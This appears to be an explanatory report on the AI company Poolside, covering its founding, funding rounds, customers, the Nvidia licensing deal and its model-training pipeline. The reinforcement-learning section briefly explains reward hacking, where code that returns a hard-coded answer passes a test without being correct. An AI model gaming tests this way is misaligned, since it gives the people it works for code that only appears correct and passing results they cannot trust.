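# Poolside's history from its founding in 2023 to its $6 billion agreement with Nvidia

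## Poolside and the terms needed to follow its history

Poolside is an American artificial intelligence company that trains models to write software. Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Eiso Kant, a software developer, founded it in 2023, and it drew attention for coding models aimed at government and defense, according to the Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*. In August 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software Poolside uses to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invested another $1 billion in the company, which stays independent. These terms come from Poolside's letter to its investors, as reported in TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

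### Timeline

The early dates are the least certain. Those for the first funding rounds and for the agreement with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, come from an anonymous company profile at yespress. An unofficial index of AI labs, labindex, lists the same October 2024 round and also dates the spring 2026 releases. The sources are more reliable for Poolside's deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and for the July 2026 model, which were announced in a press release by CoreWeave (2025) and by Poolside (2026) itself, respectively.

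| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Warner and Kant found Poolside | yespress |
| August 2023 | Poolside raises $26 million in a seed round led by Redpoint Ventures | yespress |
| October 2024 | Poolside raises $500 million at a $3 billion valuation | yespress, labindex |
| December 2024 | An agreement with AWS brings Poolside's first models to Amazon's cloud | yespress |
| October 2025 | CoreWeave agrees to supply more than 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips; Nvidia commits up to $1 billion | CoreWeave, TNW |
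| Winter 2025–26 | Poolside fails to raise $2 billion for the chips and loses them; in January it spins out its data center business | TNW |
| April 28, 2026 | Poolside releases Laguna XS.2, a coding model that anyone may download, alongside the larger Laguna M.1 | labindex |
| June 18, 2026 | Laguna M.1 becomes downloadable too | labindex |
| July 21, 2026 | Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside |
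| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside reach the $6 billion agreement | TNW |
| December 2026 | On the letter's schedule, Poolside has one more year to distribute the $6 billion to its investors | TNW |

### How a coding model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training is the process of setting these parameters. The model's input and output are divided into tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long.

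Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Poolside trained its first two Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens. For the smaller model, XS.2, the training mixture was 30.6% raw code and 25.2% web pages, and another quarter was synthetic text and text about code.

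The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. On the model card for Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1-base*, the sample request is "Once upon a time," which the model is meant to continue. A base model given a bug report may well produce another bug report rather than a fix.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into one that carries out tasks. Poolside begins with a stage it calls mid-training, which uses about 60 billion tokens of conversations, worked reasoning and coding sessions. Supervised fine-tuning follows, with three passes of roughly 40 billion tokens each, about 85% of them from records of an agent working on code. The two stages use about 180 billion tokens in total, or 0.6% of the number used in pre-training. In both, the model still learns by imitation, predicting the next token of examples that a person or another model has already produced.

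Reinforcement learning drops the examples and scores the model's own attempts. Suppose the task is to repair a function that should return the median of a list:

```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

A test calls it on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 2.5. The function returns 3, so the test fails. The model runs the test, reads the failure and rewrites the last line to average the two middle values:

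```
    n = len(xs)
    return (xs[(n - 1) // 2] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

When the model stops, the training system runs the tests on its code. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Nobody reads the code or judges its style. For work on existing software, Poolside uses the project's own unit tests and adds small penalties, such as −0.1 for a malformed command or for giving up too early.

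The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Poolside weights that average by the length of each attempt, but the weighting has no effect when the attempts are equally long. If one of four equally long attempts passes, it scores 1 − 0 = 1, and training makes its tokens more likely. Each failed attempt scores 0 − 1/3, about −0.33, and its tokens become less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every score is zero and the attempts don't change the model, so Poolside discards tasks that the starting model always solves or never solves.

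Code can pass a test without being correct. A function that returned 2.5 whatever the list would earn the full reward from the test above. Researchers call this reward hacking, and guarding against it takes a lot of work.

### Coding agents and harnesses

A model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test, so even the median repair needed a second program around the model, called the harness. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. When the model's output includes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. A coding agent is a model working in this loop to plan, edit files, run commands and read the results over many steps. *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1*, from the venture investor's newsletter Air Street Press, describes sessions that go on for hours with no human involved.

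Poolside's website shows a much shorter example in pool, the company's own harness. The user asks the agent to audit a shop's checkout code for race conditions, which are bugs that depend on which of two operations finishes first. The agent reads one file, edits it and runs the tests, and 12 pass.

Poolside runs reinforcement learning inside the same harness it ships to customers, so the model's habits come to fit that harness. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) lists as a limitation that the model sometimes calls a tool the way it is used to when another developer's harness defines that tool slightly differently. A coding agent's benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and scores from different harnesses are less comparable than a ranking suggests.

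### Total and active parameters

The Laguna models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts splits the bulk of most layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. Laguna XS.2 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one additional shared expert that processes every token.

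Such a model therefore has two sizes. Total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and active parameters are the part used for any one token. Laguna S 2.1 has 118 billion total and 8 billion active:

8 ÷ 118 ≈ 0.068, or about 7% per token.

The next token may go to different experts, so a long passage uses far more than 7% of the model. The share of parameters used for a token also differs from the share of experts chosen, because some components, including the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, are used for every token. XS.2, for example, uses 3% of its routed experts for a token but 9% of its parameters (3 billion of 33.4 billion).

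The computation a model needs depends on its active parameters, with roughly two arithmetic operations for each one per token. S 2.1 therefore needs about 16 billion operations to process a token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 236 billion. Memory use depends on the total parameters, since any expert may be needed next. At two bytes per parameter, S 2.1 takes up 236 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 59 gigabytes, so Poolside can offer it for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

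Developers often include both sizes in a model's label. S 2.1 is labeled "118B-A8B". The Chinese model Kimi K3 is labeled "2.8T-A50B" because it has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active, which is under 2%.

### Open weights, open source and API access

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, also called weights, anyone may download, run and adjust. 권 cites lower running costs and easier customization as its advantages over closed models. Someone who downloads Laguna S 2.1 can use it without sending code to another company, train it further on private material, and keep using it whatever happens to Poolside.

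The download does not include the training data or the software that turned the data into a model. Kant said in July 2026, on the Latent Space podcast episode *Inside the Model Factory*, that having the weights "does not allow them ultimately to recreate what you're doing". Nvidia can download Laguna for free, like anyone else, but a license could still be worth paying for because the $6 billion is for the software used to make the model.

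Open source requires more than releasing a model's weights. In ordinary software, it means that the public gets the source code and may change it and pass it on. The nearest equivalent for a model would be releasing the training code plus the data, or enough detail about the data to assemble something like it. Poolside publishes long accounts of its methods, which Kant values as open research, but he also spoke of "challenges around releasing data sets". People in the industry use the terms loosely. Kant says "open source" when talking about releasing weights, and TNW uses the phrase for Laguna.

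A user who accesses a model through an API (application programming interface) does not get a copy of it. The user's program sends text to the provider's servers, which run the model and send text back, and the provider charges by the token. The provider can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Anthropic's Claude models are available only on terms like these. An open-weight model can also be offered through an API, as Laguna S 2.1 is. At its release, the paid service on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, cost $0.10 per million tokens sent and $0.20 per million received. But any company with suitable chips can host the same model files, which limits what Poolside can charge.

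### Chips, power and buildings

These models are trained on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many arithmetic operations at once. A GPU cluster is a large number of GPUs joined by a fast network so they can work on a single job. Poolside pre-trained Laguna M.1 on 6,144 Nvidia H200 GPUs and Laguna S 2.1 on 4,096.

A rough calculation shows why training takes thousands of GPUs. Training requires about six operations per active parameter per token, so S 2.1, with 8 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, required about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. One H200 might sustain 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, and would need about 130 years. If the work were divided perfectly among 4,096 H200s, it would take less than two weeks. Real runs lose time to faults and coordination, and post-training adds more time. Poolside took 60 days from the start of pre-training to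 release.

The connections between chips matter as much as the number of chips. After each training step, the chips must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can use them. A large model also does not fit on one chip. Training keeps a full-precision copy of M.1's 225.8 billion parameters, which takes up about 900 gigabytes, while an H200 holds 141. Poolside spreads the experts over groups of eight chips, so at every mixture-of-experts layer tokens travel to the chip that holds their expert and back again. On a slow network most of the chips would be idle, so a few thousand chips scattered among different data centers are a poor substitute for a cluster. During reinforcement learning, Poolside also kept two or three chips generating attempts for every chip updating the model.

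A company cannot get a new cluster of this kind at short notice. According to NVIDIA, it takes choosing a site, securing power, construction and bringing up the hardware before computing capacity is usable. Recent projects in Texas suggest how long this takes. Galaxy Digital, a data center developer, registered a $1.3 billion building on November 23, 2026, with completion due in June 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026). Near Midland, an unnamed AI lab has signed for the first phase of a 486-megawatt power project. That phase should start service in late 2027, and a connection to the public grid could follow from 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026).

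So a lab that wants new capacity has to commit to it a year or more before the first training run, and longer before any resulting model brings in revenue. A lab that rents from a cloud company doesn't have to handle the construction, but it still needs the money in place when the chips are ready. Poolside did not have the money in time for the CoreWeave cluster. In a letter quoted by TNW, Poolside told investors that the constraint on building the next generation of models was "not only capital" but also "physical data center space and contracted compute".

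## Founding, early funding and first coding products, 2023 to 2024

### Sourced, the first attempt

Poolside was Eiso Kant's second attempt to build language models for code. In 2015 he read an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on recurrent neural networks, in which a small network wrote imitation Shakespeare and imitation program code one character at a time. Kant already had a startup, and he told Latent Space that he switched it to this work overnight.

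The company was Sourced, which styled itself source{d}. It was fully open source, had a staff of about 40, and had spent $12 million of its investors' money by the end of 2019. Kant calls it the biggest failure of his career.

The team tried the network designs of the day. They applied convolutional networks, best known from image recognition, to the structure of programs. They added attention, which lets a network look back at the relevant parts of its input, to recurrent networks. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Sourced worked on that too. Kant says they were on the right track and missed only one thing, that "we should have just kept scaling up." He credits Google and OpenAI with the confidence to do so. In a January 2025 interview with the World Economic Forum, he said Sourced had been too early.

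The second explanation is probably closer to the truth. If all 40 people had worked there for four and a half years, $12 million would come to about $67,000 per person per year, with nothing left over for computers. Even a team that had understood scaling in 2017 could not have scaled its models far on that budget. Kant says in an article by AWS (2025) that Poolside's founders, by contrast, knew from the start they would need at least 10,000 GPUs within 12 months.

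After Sourced, Kant ran Athenian, which sold analytics to engineering teams. The Org's *Eiso Kant* lists his time there as December 2019 to May 2023. For the first two of those years he hardly looked at language models. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, old acquaintances started texting him, and he got out his slides from Sourced.

### The founders and their titles

Jason Warner ran engineering at Heroku, a platform for running applications in the cloud, from 2014 to 2017. He then became chief technology officer of GitHub, where he oversaw the launch of the coding assistant Copilot. *Poolside* (Dayan, 2025), a company profile from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, reports that Warner approached Kant in 2017 about buying Sourced because he wanted its technology at the core of GitHub. Kant turned the offer down, but the two became friends and for a while recorded a podcast together.

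Warner, Poolside's chief executive, left GitHub in July 2021 and was a managing director at the venture capital firm Redpoint until 2023. Redpoint then led Poolside's first funding round, becoming its earliest large backer. Poolside had no technology yet, so Redpoint invested more because it trusted Warner than because of anything the company had built.

Margarida Garcia was also on the founding team, though sources don't count her as a co-founder. According to MIT Technology Review's *Margarida Garcia*, she had joined Sourced when it consisted only of its founders, later served as chief operating officer of the genomics company Lifebit, and spent two years as a venture capitalist. That article and Sifted's *Margarida Garcia* both list her as vice president of operations. In the transcript of his Latent Space interview, Kant calls "Margarita" the company's CEO, which is almost certainly a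 transcription error.

Warner and Kant became co-CEOs, apparently in the first half of 2026. The AWS article of April 2025 listed Warner as chief executive and Kant as chief technology officer, and Globes' *Poolside AI targets Israel’s defense sector* (2025), published that December, still listed Warner as CEO. In 2026 the conference organizer AI Engineer lists both as co-CEOs, and Latent Space gave Kant that title in July.

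Poolside was founded in April 2023, according to the press release for its third funding round (Poolside, 2024). The founders planned to call the company Snowball until they found that Amazon held the trademark. Warner then suggested Bedrock, which was also the name of an Amazon product. Around then, the founders were at a large technology company's annual conference, discussing a deal in which that company would supply computing power and get perpetual access to what Poolside made. The technology company's chief scientist worried about being overheard and suggested moving to the restaurant by the pool. The deal never happened. Kant says the name reminds the founders not to "round down our ambitions," because the deal would have been the easy path.

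### Two premises about AI progress

Kant says the company was based on the beliefs that the capabilities of language models would keep compounding and that reinforcement learning would become the biggest driver of those capabilities.

Kant recalls that in 2023 most people were still arguing over whether language models were "stochastic parrots," a critics' phrase for systems that recombine text without understanding it. He says most of the conversations for the $500 million round in 2024 were about that question. His account is believable for the investors he was meeting, but it doesn't describe the leading labs, which shared Poolside's belief in compounding progress and had already bet enormous sums on it. Kant credits those labs with the persistence that Sourced lacked.

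AI coding continued to improve. In 2024 the startup Cognition's agent Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, which Dayan lists as a leading result. By July 2026 even a fairly small model like Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 could work on a task for hours.

The founders' timetable has been less accurate. In January 2025 Kant told the World Economic Forum that AI would match people at all knowledge work in 18 months if things went well and 36 if they went badly. This had not happened when the 18 months ended in July 2026, and the 36 months end in January 2028. Warner gave Globes the same range, 18 months to three years, in December 2025, which made the predicted dates almost a year later than Kant's.

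The belief in reinforcement learning was the more distinctive of the two. Kant's argument starts from what the internet lacks. It is full of finished work, such as articles and programs, but has little of the thinking that came before. Running a program supplies some of the missing feedback, cheaply enough to repeat millions of times. Poolside named its version of the method Reinforcement Learning from Code Execution Feedback, or RLCEF, and built a training environment from more than half a million real software projects. (How the company engineered this belongs with the Model Factory.)

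Kant says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not hold this view in 2023. Taken literally, that is an overstatement, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT, with rewards based on people's ratings of its answers. Poolside differed in treating the technique as the main source of new ability, while others mostly used it to refine a model that had learned nearly everything in pre-training.

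Opinion in the field then moved quickly toward Poolside's view. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other labs followed. Research outside Poolside also supported learning from executed code. The paper *RLEF* describes training models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on competitive programming tasks, using the results of running their code as feedback. Both models improved by a large margin and needed fewer attempts per problem. Before this training, models had used such feedback poorly, and did better by starting afresh each time than by trying to repair a failed program.

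It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning is the *biggest* driver, because it works only on a model that pre-training has already made capable. But the founders were broadly right, and early. Their problem was that much richer companies came to agree with them. When the journalist Alex Konrad asked about this in June 2025, the founders answered that Poolside had the world's largest code execution environment. Kant said, "It only takes one breakthrough to turn the tables on everyone" (Konrad 2025, *'Alien Intelligence'*).

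### Hiring outside the Bay Area

Poolside began with a rule against hiring researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of the leading American labs recruit. The founders expected a bidding war there, so they looked for researchers elsewhere, including Seattle, the middle of the United States, Serbia, Taiwan and Singapore. The company worked remotely and opened offices in Paris and London. It has since hired in Silicon Valley.

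Kant admits that the policy slowed Poolside down at first. None of the founders came from an AI lab, and the team lacked the informal knowledge that researchers in the Bay Area share. They read the published papers and wrote their training software from scratch. When the company had about five people, they lost three weeks to a bug in the optimizer, the part of the software that sets how much each parameter changes, and wondered whether they should have copied someone else's code. Kant thinks the experience made the team more resilient, and he says very few people have left. By late 2024 Poolside had recruited from DeepMind, Yandex, Amazon and Uber.

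The Paris office also left the company with a reputation for being French. In *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product*, Berthelot and Ghosh (2024) called it "Paris-based" and, citing earlier reports, wrote that it had relocated to France in 2023. They grouped it with Mistral AI and H, two Parisian startups that had also raised very large sums. Kant disputes that Poolside was French. "We from day zero were an American company," he told Latent Space, adding that the mistake had been haunting Poolside for years.

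Kant seems to be right on the legal facts. Leprince-Ringuet (2024), in *AI startup Poolside raises $500m Series B*, reported that the founders created Poolside in the United States and then opened a subsidiary in Paris. The confusion is understandable, though, because much of the early money was French, including investments from the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Kant doesn't explain why the label bothered him so much, but one likely reason is that Poolside wanted to sell to American defense and government agencies, which care where a supplier comes from.

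### Three funding rounds

Poolside had raised $626 million by October 2024. The company counts two early rounds, a $26 million seed and a $100 million Series A. Some accounts instead report a $126 million seed round, which is the sum of the two.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2023 | Seed | $26 million | Redpoint Ventures | $526 million, for seed and Series A together |
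| By August 2023 | Series A | $100 million | Felicis Ventures | as above |
| October 2, 2024 | Series B | $500 million | Bain Capital Ventures | $3 billion |

The $526 million comes from Dayan. It equals a round $400 million plus the $126 million raised, so it probably includes the new money.

The $3 billion valuation took longer to establish. In 2024, Clark's *AI Startup Poolside Wants a $2 Billion Valuation* reported the lower figure in its title, citing a person briefed on the deal, and noted that Poolside had not released its coding assistant or earned any revenue. By September 12, Berthelot and Ghosh's sources put the valuation at $3 billion. Poolside declined to confirm that figure when it announced the round on October 2, but did so two months later in a joint announcement with Amazon, its new cloud partner (*poolside and AWS announce strategic agreement to enable secure customized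 generative AI*, 2024). Dayan still gave $2 billion the following May. That figure was most likely an early asking price that continued to be repeated.

By either figure, investors were paying a great deal for a company that had shown them only a demo. Cognition had reached a $2 billion valuation in April 2024. Windsurf, another coding startup, reached $1.25 billion that August with more than 700,000 users. Poolside had pilot projects with large companies, a chief technology officer who had spent years on the problem, and a chief executive who had overseen Copilot. The price also reflected Poolside's plan to buy a training cluster, which a startup that puts its own interface on someone else's model doesn't need.

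Nvidia bought shares in Poolside's $500 million round, almost two years before the $6 billion agreement. Poolside named it among the corporate investors that joined before the final closing, along with the venture arms of Citi, Capital One, HSBC, LG and eBay. *Investing in poolside, the Company Building the World's Most Capable AI Code*, by Carbonara and O'Byrne of Citi, gives the same list. Nvidia did not lead the round, and none of the investors published the size of its share.

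Nvidia was both an investor in Poolside and its main supplier. Poolside said the funding had allowed it to bring 10,000 Nvidia GPUs online, and it had signed several deals for Nvidia chips with Iris Energy, an Australian data center company that also mines Bitcoin. Some of Nvidia's investment presumably came back to it indirectly through chip sales.

### The first models and the assistant

Poolside's first products were two models and a program for using them. The larger model, malibu, handled more complex tasks, such as generating code from a description, writing tests and documentation, and refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The smaller model, point, completed code as the developer typed. Completions are only useful if they arrive before the developer finishes the line, and the research firm Sacra reports that Poolside designed point to respond in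 under 200 milliseconds. Point accepted up to 100,000 tokens of text at once, compared with more than a million for malibu.

Developers used both through the poolside Assistant, which ran in common code editors and web browsers. It answered questions about a codebase and wrote or edited code on request. It also showed its plan for a task and let the user change the plan before it continued.

A bank or an arms maker could get roughly this from Copilot, but Poolside also offered to install the whole system, including the models, inside the customer's own network. "The AI is coming to your data," Kant told the World Economic Forum. The system could run in a private section of a cloud service or on the customer's own servers, including "air-gapped" ones with no connection to the internet. For defense customers, Poolside also put models on individual workstations.

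Poolside then trained each customer's copy further on that customer's code and documentation, which adapted it to the customer's internal libraries and habits. What came from this training stayed with the customer, so Poolside could not use it to improve malibu for everyone else. This is part of why the company cared so much about reinforcement learning from executed code, which supplied training material that did not depend on customers' data.

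The arrangement took a lot of labor because Poolside had to get its system working inside each client's network and keep it working there, which a company that sells access through an API doesn't have to do. Customers told Dayan in late 2024 that Poolside's team was too small to give large organizations enough support after the sale.

For legal reasons, Poolside also excluded code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the related AGPL and other "copyleft" licenses from its training data, according to *Accelerate Government Innovation with Secure, AI-Enabled Models for Software Development*, a page from Carahsoft, which resells software to government agencies. The GPL lets anyone use and change the code it covers, but anyone who distributes a program containing that code must release the program's source under the same terms. A company whose AI assistant reproduced GPL code could therefore,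 in theory, face a demand to publish its own software.

Carbonara and O'Byrne go further and write that Poolside filtered out all copyrighted material. This cannot be literally true of a model trained on open-source projects, since nearly all open-source code is copyrighted and licensed on generous terms. The narrower claim that Poolside excluded copyleft code makes sense, but customers could not check it because the company kept its training data private.

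### The agreement with Amazon

Poolside and Amazon Web Services announced a multi-year agreement on December 4, 2024. Amazon's customers could immediately install Poolside's system on EC2, Amazon's computer rental service. They would "soon" be able to use it through Bedrock, where Amazon runs models from several developers and offers them through one API.

Bedrock would spare Poolside much of the installation work, and large companies could buy Poolside's products under their existing Amazon contracts, without a new round of procurement. Amazon gained a user for Trainium, its AI chip, which competes with Nvidia's. Poolside agreed to run malibu and point on Trainium. By April 2025 it was also planning to train models on the chip's second generation, but it stayed with Nvidia for the Laguna models.

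It is unclear how much of the Bedrock half of the agreement was carried out. In April 2025 AWS published an article saying that malibu and point had recently become available there, with Warner describing Poolside as a "first party offering." But the title of AWS's product page, *poolside in Amazon Bedrock*, still included "coming soon" in June 2026. Perhaps only a few selected customers had access, since Amazon would surely have updated the page within a year of a general release. There is better evidence for the EC2 route, because at least one named customer came to Poolside through Amazon.

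### Customers and revenue

That customer was RTX, the American defense contractor formerly called Raytheon Technologies. According to Globes, Poolside began serving RTX through an Amazon platform in the first quarter of 2025. Globes also lists In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, as a Poolside investor. In-Q-Tel is not on the investor list Poolside published in October 2024, so it either invested later or did not want to be named.

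Otherwise the company described its customers only by type. In September 2024 a person familiar with the matter told Berthelot and Ghosh that Poolside was concentrating on winning over developers, while Mistral had corporate clients. If that was ever the plan, it had changed by the October announcement, which was about the world's 2,000 largest companies and the public sector. Poolside had hired Paul St. John, GitHub's former head of revenue, in April to sell to such businesses. By January 2025 it sold only to organizations with at least 3,000 developers, and Kant mentioned some with as many as 200,000. He said most of the largest banks employ 30,000 to 50,000 developers each. Several banks had invested in Poolside, but whether they also bought its product is not public.

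In June 2025 the founders told Konrad that they had customers in defense, financial services, industrial manufacturing, software and the public sector, but would not name any or give a revenue figure. One customer told Dayan that Poolside charged by use, with discounts for higher volume, and that the price depended on things like the type of GPU and the amount of support.

Clark's report of no revenue in 2024 is the only direct evidence on sales from this period. By Dayan's figures, annualized revenue at Cursor, a code editor built partly on general-purpose models, rose from $4 million in April 2024 to $300 million in May 2025, when Poolside's product was still closed to the public. The comparison suggests the scale of sales Poolside was missing. Selling to a few very large, cautious organizations takes a long time, and Poolside had to pay for a training cluster in the meantime. In its October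 2024 announcement, Poolside called a "powerful revenue engine" key to staying in the race.

### What outsiders could check

Poolside said it was building the world's most capable AI for software development. Nobody outside the company and its customers could test how close it had come, because the public could neither use malibu nor download it. The announcement with Amazon included neither benchmark scores nor the models' sizes. According to the announcement, Poolside had trained the models on the world's largest pool of code execution data, but there was no independent measurement of that pool.

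Kant gave productivity figures for the industry as a whole but cited no trial of Poolside's assistant. He told the World Economic Forum that AI was making software developers 15 to 30% more productive, and elsewhere in the same conversation said 10 to 30%. The few public comments from customers were mixed. One early user told Dayan that the size of Poolside's team, its GPUs and its model might all be holding back sales.

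Poolside publicly demonstrated a second-generation model called Malibu Agent at an AI Engineer conference in 2025. Kant opened a database program written in Ada, an older language common in critical infrastructure and satellites, and asked the assistant what the code did. The assistant inspected the project and described it. Ada suited an audience of defense contractors, who have a lot of old code and few people who can read it. But the presenters had chosen the program and the questions, and such a demonstration can't show how often the model fails.

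The large investors presumably saw more than the public did, and some of them had engineers who could judge it. Their investment is still weak evidence of malibu's quality because, according to Kant, the debate in those meetings was mostly about whether AI would keep improving at all. Laguna XS.2, released in April 2026, was the first Poolside model that anyone could download and test.

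## The Model Factory: how Poolside builds its models

Poolside trained Laguna XS.2 with its Model Factory, the software that Nvidia agreed to license about four months after the model's release. It covers everything from cleaning web pages to testing the finished model. Kant told Latent Space that it has grown from a handful of components to thousands.

He recalls that in 2023 training usually relied on shell scripts, tangled code and patched-together data pipelines. Poolside put engineers with experience of large distributed systems on its research team from the start. They aimed to shorten the path from a researcher's idea to a trustworthy result, and from there to the next model.

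A hypothetical experiment shows how the parts work together. A researcher suspects that a coding model would improve if math made up 9% of its training text instead of 6%. To test this, the researcher must train two small models, one on each mix, and be sure that any difference between them comes from the math.

### Preparing and mixing the data

Much of the raw data comes from the web. A parser extracts the text from each page, and later steps keep the English pages and remove near-duplicates. Poolside then uses a model to rate each page on qualities such as educational value and information density. The pipeline combines these ratings into one score, throws out about a quarter of the pages as noise, and samples higher-scoring pages more heavily.

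Poolside filtered M.1's training data more strictly than XS.2's. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the data for M.1 included so little of the most valuable text that the model was trained on it too many times. The looser filters used for XS.2 yield about twice as many unique tokens, according to Poolside's *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*. Poolside also had language models rewrite existing documents, for example by turning math into code. This synthetic text made up about 13% of XS.2's training mix.

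Each step saves its output as a new version without changing the old ones, a practice engineers call immutable data. Dagster, an open-source program for managing data pipelines, records the code and inputs behind every version. Researchers can trace any token in the training data back to its source document.

The next decision is how much of each kind of data to use. Poolside had more than 50 groups of sources, too many to balance by hand, so it built a tool called AutoMixer. One AutoMixer run trains about 60 small models, each on a different mix, and tests them on abilities such as coding, math and common sense. Poolside uses the results to fit functions that predict a model's scores from its mix. The tool then searches for the mix x that maximizes

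Σ wⱼ fⱼ(x) − λ D(x, x₀)

Here fⱼ(x) is the predicted score on ability j, and wⱼ is the weight Poolside gives that ability. D measures the distance from x₀, a starting mix that people designed, and λ sets the penalty for that distance. Without the penalty, the search might choose an extreme mix unlike any the 60 models trained on, where the predictions are unreliable.

Each small model has about half a billion parameters and trains on about 60 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training all 60 models takes at most 2% of the computation used to pre-train XS.2.

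Poolside tested the optimized mix on a larger model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the hand-designed mix, it raised the score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, by 43%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test the search had not used, by 39%. Scores on four commonsense tests fell by about 1% to 7%. These are relative changes, so a 43% gain could mean going from 20 points to about 29.

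### From data to an evaluated model

Kant says that labs typically finished a dataset, packaged it and copied it to every machine in the cluster before training began. Fixing one mistake meant doing all of this again. Poolside instead uses a service called Blender to stream data into training as the model needs it. The researcher specifies what share of each source to use and how often to repeat it, and training can start while other parts of the data are still being prepared. Changing the mix for the math experiment means editing a few numbers.

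Streaming works because text takes little bandwidth. If pre-training took three of the five weeks between the start of XS.2's training and its release, streaming 30 trillion tokens required about 17 million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 66 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry.

Poolside trains its models with code called Titan. Titan splits a model and its data across GPUs, computes the updates and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. The same code handles pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on anything from one machine to the full cluster.

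Titan replaced an earlier codebase called Monster. *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, by Kant and Joe Rowell, a founding engineer at Poolside, recounts Monster's history. It describes Monster as a mix of Poolside's own code and open-source libraries, although Kant has talked of starting from scratch. The team had only a few machines when they wrote Monster. They tuned its individual parts so heavily that the whole became hard to change, and they had to build almost every new feature themselves. Then the developers of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for AI, published TorchTitan, a template for training on many GPUs. Poolside built Titan on top of TorchTitan and had made more than 2,200 changes by May 2026.

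Large training runs break often. The first version of Malibu needed weeks of near-constant attention from engineers. Poolside now stress-tests each machine before a run. If training stalls for about ten minutes, software replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the last checkpoint. An engineer gets an urgent call only if training is still down after about an hour. Kant says nobody on call had to step in during the training of Laguna S 2.1. He adds that something usually breaks in the first six hours of a run, because of a wrong setting or a similar mistake, but those hours fall within the working day.

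The most dangerous faults don't stop a training run. In one case, a single machine was making arithmetic errors, and it had already been used in earlier runs, where the effects were subtle. Poolside catches such errors by comparing copies of the model that should be identical.

Each new checkpoint can trigger tests automatically, as often as every few hundred training steps in large runs. Atlas, the component that runs trained models, generates the answers. If an answer is a program, the system runs it in a container, an isolated software environment with everything the program needs. The scores, training time and hardware use go to a dashboard, where the researcher can compare the 6% model with the 9% one.

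### Two runs that differ in one setting

The settings for the invented math experiment might look like this:

```
                  Run A     Run B
code version      4f2a      4f2a
web data          v31       v31
random seed       7         7
learning rate     0.0005    0.0005
math share        0.06      0.09
```

The other shares shrink a little in run B to make room. Suppose model A solves 31% of the test problems and model B solves 34%. Either the new mix helped or the difference is due to chance, which the researcher can check by repeating both runs with other random seeds.

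Suppose a colleague improved the web filter between the two runs and overwrote the old data. Model B would get better web pages as well as more math, and the researcher might credit the math for all three points. Nobody could repeat run A to check, because its data would be gone. With immutable data, run B uses version 31 unless the researcher changes that line, and anyone who compares the two lists later can see whether it changed. Versioned code protects against changes in the training program in the same way.

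About 5% of the tokens in M.1's training were padding, filler that brings sequences up to the same length. The router sent every padding token in a batch to the same expert, which could overload that expert. Poolside added an option to leave padding out of the routing and found in further experiments that training was more stable with it.

Many small runs can also help to set up one that the company can afford only once. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too high, training can become unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly. Poolside trained models of four sizes, at six learning rates and on five amounts of data, which makes 120 runs if it tried every combination. It then fitted a formula for the best rate:

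lr = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For XS.2, with 3 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens, this gives a learning rate of 0.00032. XS.2 also processed three times as many tokens per update as the small models, and a standard rule multiplies the rate by √3 to allow for that, giving 0.00055. Poolside used 0.0005 to be safe. This was a long extrapolation, since the small models trained on at most 480 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of XS.2's total. XS.2's pre-training ran without stability problems.

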